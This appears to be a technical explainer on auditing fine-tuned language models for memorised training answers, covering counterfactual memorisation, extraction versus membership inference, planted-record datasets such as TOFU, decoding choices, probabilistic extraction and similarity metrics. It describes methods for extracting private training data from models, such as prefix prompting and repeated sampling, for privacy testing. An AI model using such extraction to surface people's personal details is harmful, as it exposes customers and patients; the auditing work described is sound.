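# Testing whether fine-tuned language models repeat their training answers

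## The test, the data it checks and what counts as memorisation

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. This is a privacy problem for a developer who has fine-tuned a model on a company's records, because anyone who uses the finished product might get a customer's details back. An obvious check is to ask the model the training questions again and measure how closely its replies resemble the training answers. The developer counts replies that score above a chosen threshold as high-risk and reports their share as a measure of memorisation. The check takes little effort and needs only the training data and access to the model. The meaning of the resulting percentage depends on choices made at every step and on how "memorisation" is defined.

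### How a model learns question-and-answer pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets most of the probability and tens of thousands of other tokens share the rest. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is greedy decoding; drawing each token at random according to its probability is sampling. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it:

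$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training text more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the mathematically ideal solution is to memorise which token follows each opening stretch of text in the training set. Large models fall well short of this on average, but they still memorise some passages.

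Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, here pairs of a training question and a training answer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its objective as

$$\max \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning trains the model to make each next token of the training answer more probable, given the question and the answer so far. A model that met this objective perfectly would return every training answer verbatim. The test therefore checks for behaviour that fine-tuning makes more likely, and some resemblance between replies and training answers is a sign that the fine-tuning worked.

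Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the untuned model. Even an addition this small can store private details. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used LoRA with $r = 16$ and recovered email addresses and phone numbers that recurred often enough in the data.

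Fine-tuning data deserves attention because, as Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) write in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, fine-tuning sets are "small, targeted, and potentially very private", whereas the first round of training mostly uses large public corpora. A diagnostic chatbot needs conversations between patients and doctors, a support bot needs old tickets, and an office assistant needs internal documents. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 real inpatient records from one American hospital system.

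Because fine-tuning sets are small, developers often train on them several times, and repetition is one of the strongest known causes of memorisation. The first, much larger round of training often makes only one pass, or epoch, through its data. In fine-tuning, Noor and colleagues trained for three epochs and Mireshghallah and colleagues for twenty. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, trained for up to eight, on at most 5,000 samples. The same person may also appear in several records. If a customer's phone number is in five tickets, the model trains on that number fifteen times over three epochs.

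### One pair from question to flag

Suppose an internet provider fine-tunes a model on 500 old support tickets. One ticket pairs the training question "My router shows a red light after the update, what should I do?" with the training answer "Hold the reset button for twelve seconds, then ring Dana Whitlock on extension 4471."

1. The developer puts the training question to the fine-tuned model, with no other material in the prompt.
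2. The model generates an answer: "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then ring Dana Whitlock on extension 4471."
3. A program computes a similarity score. Say the score is the share of the training answer's words that reappear in the same order. Thirteen of the fourteen do, which gives 0.93.
4. The developer compares the score with the threshold, here 0.80, and flags the pair.
5. After doing the same for the other 499 pairs, the developer counts the flags. If there are 60, the flagged share is 12%.

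If the model had replied "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then ring customer support," eight of the fourteen words would match, giving a score of 0.57, and the test would not flag the pair. That seems right, since any competent model could suggest resetting a router. A stranger could not guess the name and the extension, but this kind of score gives "4471" the same weight as "the".

### Why a right answer is not yet a memorised one

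The same test also flags a pair in which the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the training answer is "Paris". The fine-tuned model replies "Paris", which gives a perfect score of 1.0. Because the untuned model would have given the same reply, as would a model fine-tuned on the same data without this pair, the flag is not evidence that the pair was in the training set.

*Counterfactual memorisation* is a definition built to exclude such cases. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) has almost the same example, "Paris is a city in France", for the general knowledge it aims to filter out. The definition compares models that trained on a sample $x$ with models that did not:

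$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S), x)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'), x)]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data with and without $x$, $A$ is the training procedure, and $L$ measures how accurately the resulting model reproduces $x$. For the Paris pair, both terms are close to 1, so the difference is close to 0. If Dana Whitlock's extension appears in only one ticket, the first term may be near 1 and the second near 0.

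A model can produce the same text as its training data without having memorised it. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They checked training passages of two families of language models and found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion would label as memorised were statistically common. Those passages came from general training corpora, so the percentages do not carry over to fine-tuned question-and-answer models. But support and medical answers are full of stock phrases and textbook facts, and I see no reason to expect the problem to be smaller there.

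Measuring counterfactual memorisation directly means retraining the model without the sample, which few developers can afford. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times to check 50 passages. Two cheaper comparisons can serve as substitutes. Putting the same question to the untuned model shows what it could answer before fine-tuning. Putting held-out questions, which come from the same source but were kept out of training, to the fine-tuned model shows how close its answers come to the reference answers through general learning alone. The first comparison is not enough by itself, because the untuned model has not learnt the provider's house style for support replies, and the fine-tuned model could outscore it just by having learnt that style.

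### Memorisation, extraction and membership

Memorisation is information stored in the model about a particular training sample, beyond what the model could predict from general learning. Extraction is prompting the model to output such a sample. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can hold a memorised sample that no prompt reliably extracts. A low similarity score therefore does not rule out that the model has memorised a pair.

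A model can also reproduce a training text by copying it from the prompt, which does not count as extraction. When Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat passages placed in the prompt, it repeated training passages and unseen ones at the same rate. Similarly, if the question in a support ticket already mentions extension 4471, the model can repeat the number without having memorised it. *TRAP* (2026) avoids this with a "closed book" test. The prompt leaves out the dossier that contains the sensitive details, so the model can fill in a missing field correctly only from memory.

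Membership inference only tries to decide whether a given sample was in the training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues divided the probability that an untuned model assigns to a sample by the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to it. A low ratio suggests that the sample was in the training set, and they set the cut-off to keep the false-positive rate within 10%. Someone who runs this attack on the router ticket must already have the ticket and learns only that the provider trained on it, whereas someone who extracts the answer learns the extension. Noor and colleagues found that a strong membership signal does not reliably identify which individual samples an attacker can extract.

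Ordinary learning is harder to separate from memorisation in question-and-answer data than in most other text, because the developer wants the model to retain the facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) use "factual memorization" to mean the ability to answer questions about facts the model saw only in documents, and they regard it as almost always desirable. Li and colleagues classify what medical models retain as beneficial (such as a clinical guideline), uninformative (a standard disclaimer) or harmful (a patient's details), but all three can receive the same similarity score.

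### What counts as a match

A verbatim match has the same words as the training answer, and a near-verbatim match has almost the same words. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* differs from the novel only by ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. An exact comparison would count that as a failure to extract, which is too strict.

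A semantic match expresses the same content in different words. "Dana Whitlock, on 4471, can help once you have reset the router" shares few word sequences with the training answer but reveals all its private information. How much difference to allow depends on the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with training questions in mathematics, accepts a semantic match even when the numbers differ. This is sensible for exercises whose value lies in their structure. The same rule would accept a reply to the router ticket with the wrong extension, which leaks much less.

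### From prefixes to questions

The research behind the test began with general-purpose models. In 2020 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. This proved that training text could be extracted from the model but gave only a very rough idea of how much it had memorised.

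Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured memorisation by prompting models with known training text. They called a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains a string $p$ of length $k$ directly before $s$, and the model produces exactly $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester supplies "My phone number is" and checks whether the number follows. In the experiments, $s$ was always 50 tokens long. As a control, they tested GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

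Mireshghallah and colleagues then tested fine-tuned models for memorisation, using membership inference and a planted secret number. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, returned to checking generated text. They split each training input into a prefix and a suffix, prompted the model with the prefix, and used a plagiarism detector instead of an exact comparison so that paraphrases also counted. They found that memorisation varied greatly with the task.

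When the prompt is a full question, it contains none of the answer. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test between this and an ordinary prefix test. After fine-tuning on medical question-and-answer pairs, the experimenters prompted with the first 100 characters of each sample and compared the output with the rest, word by word. If the question is short, those 100 characters can include the start of the answer.

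A question is also a short cue, and many training questions have fewer than 20 tokens. In the 2022 experiments, the largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. But fine-tuning taught the model to produce the answer from that exact question. Which effect is stronger will depend on the model and the data.

The most important difference for interpreting the result is that a question often has one correct answer, while a passage of prose can continue in many ways. A match of 50 tokens, about 25 words, in prose is therefore very unlikely to be luck. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe that length as the minimum that researchers tend to accept as evidence of extraction. Both the router answer, at 14 words, and "Paris", at one, are shorter than this.

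Finally, the test does not check the question, which the developer types into the prompt, because the score covers only the reply. In a medical dialogue, the question usually contains the patient's account of the symptoms. Zeng and colleagues concentrated on leakage from the inputs because, in the tasks they studied, the inputs usually held more information than the outputs.

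## Choosing the training questions and generating the answers

The same fine-tuned model can have a high or low share of replies flagged as repeating training answers, depending on which training pairs the developer tests, how they word the prompt and how they generate the replies. Readers can't infer these choices from the percentage, so anyone who publishes it should publish them too.

### Which pairs to test

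With 500 support tickets, the developer can simply test them all. With 50,000, a random draw is cheaper and gives a fair estimate of the flagged share, but it is a poor way to find the worst leaks. According to *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, a small subset of the fine-tuning samples carries a disproportionate part of the risk. The chance that a random draw of $z$ samples out of $M$ contains none of the $k$ most memorised ones is

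$$\binom{M-k}{z} \Big/ \binom{M}{z}$$

If the model has memorised five of the 50,000 tickets especially well and the developer tests 5,000, the chance of missing all five is 59%.

If some records are repeated, the developer can draw from either the rows of the dataset or its distinct records. Noor and colleagues planted 800 distinct email addresses and phone numbers in their fine-tuning data, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The 80 values that appeared 50 times make up 10% of the distinct values but 47% of the 8,450 planted rows. Models reproduce often-repeated values more readily, so the flagged share would be higher in a draw of rows than in a draw of distinct values. If each value belongs to one customer, only a draw of distinct values estimates the share of customers at risk.

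Noor and colleagues avoided the choice by testing each repetition level separately and reporting a rate for each. A developer with real data could group the records by how often they recur and sample from every group, so that the sample includes heavily repeated records even if they are rare. But pooling the groups into one percentage overstates how much of the whole dataset is flagged, unless the developer weights each group by its true size. The groups may also differ in ways other than repetition, so Noor and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same 50 values at every level.

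### TOFU and other planted records

Before fine-tuning, a model may already know the answer to a real training question. Invented records remove this possibility. The clearest example is the dataset in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), built to study unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain samples. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, so anything a model knows about these authors must come from the fine-tuning.

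The invented facts had to be impossible to guess. In a trial version, GPT-4 made up the details of 50 fictional authors. It gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. Another language model with similar tendencies might produce such details without having memorised them. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

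They fine-tuned two models on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs, put training questions to them and scored the greedy answers by ROUGE-L recall. This score is roughly the one from the router example, the share of the training answer's words that reappear in the same order. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi-1.5. Maini and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the models had learnt the material. In a memorisation test, an average of 0.98 would mean that at least 90% of the pairs exceed a threshold of 0.80.

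The scores before fine-tuning are surprisingly high for questions about people who do not exist. One likely reason is that the training answers are full sentences that reuse the words of the question. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the training answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that guesses "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" matches eight of the ten words in the training answer and scores 0.80, even though it gets the genre wrong, which is the only fact the question asks for.

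The untuned model has not learnt this style, so TOFU includes a better comparison, a "retain model" that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned only on the authors outside the tested set. It has learnt the style without being trained on the facts about the tested authors.

TOFU quickly became a standard benchmark. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It also showed that small, harmless changes to the questions in popular unlearning benchmarks could bring back information that a model had supposedly lost. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, lists two offshoots of TOFU, PerMU for robustness and R-TOFU for reasoning. *Position* (2026), a later paper about loose use of the word "unlearning", objects that several studies use TOFU without the retain model and count any failure to reproduce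 the answer as forgetting. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises the reliance on direct questions because a model can do well by refusing to answer them, even if the information can still be recovered in other ways.

Most of this criticism concerns models altered to make them forget. A result from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, applies more directly to ordinary fine-tuned models. They trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well various scores told the two groups apart. The result for ROUGE was 0.79, which means that if one picks a model at random from each group, the one trained on the facts gets the higher score about 79% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The comparison was deliberately hard, because some of the models had been trained on the facts as biographies or paraphrases instead of the tested questions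 and answers. Even so, a high ROUGE score on planted facts is weaker evidence than the jump from 0.36 to 0.98 suggests.

A random number is harder to guess than a genre. In one *TRAP* experiment, each invented job applicant has a favourite four-digit number that appears nowhere in the applicant's file. A blind guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation. However, the number must not follow a rule. In another experiment, the model had to give a portal number computed from details in the file by a hidden formula. When the formula was easy, the model learnt it and could derive the numbers without storing them.

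Planted records must be added before fine-tuning, so a developer who already has a finished model cannot use them. Results for planted records also apply to real ones only if the two are alike. Noor and colleagues cite work by Panda and colleagues in which the choice of planted record made a large difference, and tests with weak records missed leakage that tests with stronger ones revealed.

### How to word the prompt

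The exact training question should usually give the highest score, because fine-tuning made the training answer more probable after those words. A paraphrase, such as "Since the update my router has had a red light. How do I fix it?", is closer to what a customer would type. The paraphrase will score lower if that increase in probability depends on the wording of the ticket.

Paraphrasing a question can instead raise the score of a model that has been trained to withhold the answer. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the inputs raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. A developer who has added refusals or unlearning to a model should therefore test it with paraphrases as well as the original questions.

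Adding the opening words of the answer to the prompt makes a match more likely, because the model has fewer chances to phrase things differently before the private part. Noor and colleagues supplied all the text up to the email address or phone number. For the router ticket, the prompt would contain the question and "Hold the reset button for twelve seconds, then ring", and the developer would check whether "Dana Whitlock on extension 4471" follows. The score must cover only those five words. The nine words in the prompt are 64% of the training answer, so a score over the whole answer would start at 0.64 before the model had generated anything.

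The prompt's format can also affect the score. Chat models use special markers around the user's message and the reply, and developers often put a standing instruction before every training question. If the test leaves these out, the prompt differs from the fine-tuning data, and the score will probably fall even though the model has memorised just as much. Noor and colleagues used each model's own chat format in both training and testing.

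### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

If a prompt contains the answer, the test measures the model's ability to copy from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training cut-off. Without the second set, the result could have been misread as showing that the model reproduces 70% of its training texts from memory.

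The same mistake is harder to notice when a program writes the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B. The search found a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark was 22 tokens long and contained several of the remark's words.

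In question-and-answer data, a question and its answer usually share only some of their words, such as Carmen Montenegro's name. A simple precaution is to score each training question against its own training answer, as if the question were the model's reply. For the Montenegro pair, a model that just repeated the question would score 0.4, because "Carmen", "Montenegro", "predominantly" and "in" appear in both texts in the same order.

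Whole documents in the prompt are a bigger problem. Many fine-tuning sets train a model to answer from a document, so each training prompt includes a case file or an email thread. *TRAP* uses invented job applications, training the model to copy an applicant's email address, phone number and home address from a file in the prompt. The closed-book test keeps only the instruction, the applicant's name and an application number. *TRAP* also uses real medical cases with invented patient identifiers. In that test, the case description is removed and the model has to name the diagnosis from an identifier such as ZYRA-4927. The model could still guess a common diagnosis by luck, but it is less likely to guess a phone number.

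Student essays, the third kind of data in *TRAP*, have no separate source document to remove, so *TRAP* starts the prompt just after the last earlier mention of the private detail. This prevents the model from copying the detail from the prompt.

In closed-book testing, the shortened prompt differs from the one the model trained on, which may make recall harder. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model lacks the information, though a correct one is good evidence of memorisation.

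### One answer or many

Greedy decoding takes little compute and returns the same answer every time, but it doesn't show the model's other possible answers. Suppose that after "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then ring", the fine-tuned model gives "customer" a probability of 55% and "Dana" 45%. Greedy decoding always continues with "customer support". The resulting answer scores 0.57, so the test does not flag the pair. With sampling, 45% of the replies that begin this way would continue with "Dana".

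*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding matched the continuation of a training passage for 36 tokens. The model ranked the next token of the original second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and never returned to the passage. Sampling reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2% per attempt. The original passage was more probable as a whole than the greedy output, because picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sequence.

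With sampling, the number of attempts matters. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer matches the training answer. The probability that it does not match is $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one match is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

| Chance of a match per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
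|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 45% |

A developer who samples 100 answers per question and keeps the highest score will flag more pairs than one who samples a single answer, but will also get more matches by chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of matching the reference answer to a held-out question by luck, 100 attempts raise that to almost 10%. Held-out questions are therefore a fair control only if the model gets as many attempts at them as at the training questions.

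Greedy decoding sometimes finds more training text than sampling does. Suppose each token in a 50-token answer is the model's most likely next token, with a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding produces the answer every time, while a single sample produces it with a probability of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), greedy decoding beat every sampling method on the first attempt, but sampling overtook it after about 3 to 20 attempts in all but one case.

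For fine-tuned models, Noor and colleagues compared greedy decoding with ten samples per planted value and found broadly the same pattern. Ten samples are too few to reveal much about values the model rarely produces, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Leak@k* (2025) reports a larger difference between greedy decoding and sampling for TOFU questions after unlearning. Under greedy decoding, 81% of 400 questions leaked nothing. With sampling, the average leakage score of those questions rose from 0 to 0.107, but the average over all 400 hardly changed. The questions that leaked under greedy decoding must have leaked less under sampling, so the overall average hid the new leaks.

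The sampling settings affect the result too. Temperature $T$ controls how strongly the model favours its first choices. If $y(v)$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $v$, sampling picks $v$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{y(u)/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. *Leak@k* found no considerable leakage on TOFU at a temperature of 0.8 when the top-p total was 0.2. This is expected, because a total of 0.2 leaves only the most probable token whenever its probability is at least 20%. The most useful settings to test are those of the finished product, and also less restrictive ones if users can change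 the settings.

### Computing the probability directly

Estimating a probability of 0.2% by sampling takes thousands of answers per question. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can avoid this sampling by using probabilistic extraction, a method that Hayes and colleagues introduced. The developer runs the model once on the question and training answer together, which gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives $p$ for the whole answer. Before multiplying, the developer can apply the product's temperature and top-k settings to the probabilities so that $p$ reflects those settings.

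Take the router answer and treat each of its 14 words as one token. If the model gives "twelve" a probability of 30% and each of the other words 98%, then $p = 0.3 \times 0.98^{13}$, or about 23%. Greedy decoding would never produce this exact answer if "ten" had a higher probability than "twelve". The developer can also turn the formula round and compute how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen probability $q$ of at least one match:

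$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $q = 0.95$, the router answer needs 12 attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the computed and observed probabilities agreed.

They then applied the method to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, part of the training data of the Pythia models. For the version with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, while sampling with unlimited attempts could extract at most 9.04%. When they counted only passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but a lower rate under probabilistic extraction at every number of attempts.

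To check whether so many attempts would produce matches by luck, Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on emails that the model had not trained on. They found that 4.4% of the training passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the unseen passages. These were exact matches of 50 tokens, and a short support answer would be much easier to match by chance.

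The main limitation for a similarity test is that the calculation covers only one exact wording. In the *Great Gatsby* example, Cooper and colleagues list three continuations that differ by at most a few characters, with probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%. Only the second is verbatim, so probabilistic extraction gives 14.3%, although the chance of getting one of the three is 36%. When answers can leak the same extension number in many different sentences, the developer can compute the probability of the number alone after a fixed opening, or go back to sampling and score each reply.

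## Scoring how close an answer is to the training answer

Most of the scores for comparing a reply with a training answer come from other fields. Translation and summarisation researchers developed some as a cheap substitute for human graders, and search engine builders developed others to find texts on the same subject. Because the scores were made for different purposes, the same reply can score close to 0 on one and close to 1 on another.

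Take a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its advice to patients. One training answer is "Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days." Suppose the model gives one of these replies:

- **Copy:** "Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days."
- **Paraphrase:** "Amoxicillin, 500 mg every eight hours for a week."
- **Swap:** "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for seven days."

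The paraphrase reveals the whole prescription. The swap has most of the training answer's words but gives a different prescription. If the clinic wants to know whether the model leaks prescriptions, the copy and the paraphrase should score high and the swap low.

### Exact matches and shared runs

Exact match is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, so only the copy scores 1. Programs often remove punctuation and convert the texts to lowercase before comparing them. The calculations below do the same, except where they count characters.

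A less strict measure is the longest unbroken run of tokens that appears in both texts. It ranges from 0 to the length of the shorter text. The longest run that the paraphrase shares with the training answer is two words ("500 mg"), while the swap shares a run of seven words ("three times a day for seven days").

Researchers usually count only runs of matching text above a minimum length. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports the share of generated texts that contain a run of at least 50 tokens from anywhere in the training data, excluding cases where the model is stuck repeating itself. Li and colleagues use minimums of 30 and 50 tokens. A 12-word answer is too short to reach either minimum, but a lower one would count more coincidental matches. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the model reproduced 10-token continuations from unseen entries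 about 24% as often as continuations from its training data.

### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the longer length gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

Programs usually count edits in characters, but words are easier to count by hand. The swap replaces two of the twelve words, which gives $1-2/12=0.83$. The paraphrase needs nine word edits and scores 0.25. Counting characters instead gives the swap a similar score of 0.82, since it changes 11 of 60 characters.

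This score falls when the model adds text, even if the reply leaks the patient's prescription as completely as the copy does. A 60-word reply that contains the whole training answer word for word takes 48 edits to turn into that answer, so its similarity is only 0.20.

A variant called Indel similarity allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a word costs 2 instead of 1. It divides the distance by the sum of the two lengths:

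$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Indel}(A,B)}{|A|+|B|}$$

### ROUGE-L and BLEU

ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed in 2004 for grading automatic summaries, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a training answer of $m$ words and a reply of $n$ words,

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

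The score in the router example is recall $R$, the share of the training answer that appears in the reply. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply that appears in the training answer, and $F_1$ combines the two. All three range from 0 to 1.

The paraphrase shares "500", "mg" and "for" with the training answer in the same order, so its recall is 3/12, its precision 3/9 and its $F_1$ 0.29. "Amoxicillin" doesn't count, because it comes before "500 mg" in one text and after it in the other. The swap shares ten words and scores 0.83 on all three measures.

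In the 60-word reply that contains the whole prescription, recall is 1.0, precision is 0.20 and $F_1$ is 0.33. Recall is therefore better at finding a leak inside a long reply, although long replies also match more words by chance. The name "ROUGE-L" alone is ambiguous, because the summarisation contests that Lin describes counted only recall, while other users report $F_1$. If both count the same units, $F_1$ is identical to Indel similarity, since both reduce to $2\,\mathrm{LCS}/(m+n)$, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

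ROUGE-L ignores gaps, so scattered words count as much as an unbroken run. Lin illustrates this with the reference sequence A B C D E F G. The sequences A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D each share four letters with it in the right order, so they get the same score. The first would be much stronger evidence of memorisation, because a long unbroken run is less likely to occur by chance. Lin's less common variant, ROUGE-W, gives extra weight to consecutive matches and scores the two sequences 0.571 and 0.286.

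Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced another widely used score in 2002, this time for machine translation. BLEU looks for runs of one to four words from the reply in the reference text. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\times\left(\prod_{n=1}^{4}p_n\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for replies that consist almost entirely of the reference's phrases.

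For the swap, the four shares are 10/12, 7/11, 5/10 and 4/9. There is no length penalty, and the result is 0.59. The paraphrase shares five single words and one pair but no run of three, so one factor is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Zero scores are rare for whole translated documents, which BLEU was designed to score, but common for single short answers. Many programs avoid them by adding a small constant to the counts, but the scores of short answers then depend partly on that constant.

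| Score | Copy | Paraphrase | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest shared run, in words | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Levenshtein similarity, by words | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L $F_1$ | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Exact match can't tell the paraphrase from the swap. All the other scores rank the wrong prescription far above the leaked one.

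### Embeddings and BERTScore

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that scores for text embeddings fall between 0 and 1 in practice.

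The copy scores 1. The paraphrase should do much better than it did on the word-based scores, because a good embedding model gives "every eight hours" and "three times a day" similar vectors. The swap will usually score high too, because the vector summarises the whole sentence, and the swap is the same kind of instruction on the same kind of subject. General training on similarity doesn't make a model give more weight to the drug and the dose than to the other ten words. Whether the paraphrase or the swap scores higher depends on the embedding model.

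Tests on similar sentences support this. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) lists cosine similarities from three embedding models for pairs of medical phrases with opposite meanings. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, while "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. Because scores vary between models, a cosine similarity means little unless the developer also names the embedding model. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" scored 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

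Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit numbers like Dana Whitlock's extension, the average was exactly 50%. This test is demanding because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, so a model could fail it and still give the two answers noticeably different vectors. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the embeddings of bare numbers and found that, for 19 of 24 models, similarity tracked how the numbers look more closely than it tracked their values. Doses of 500 mg and 50 mg might therefore score as more similar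 than they should.

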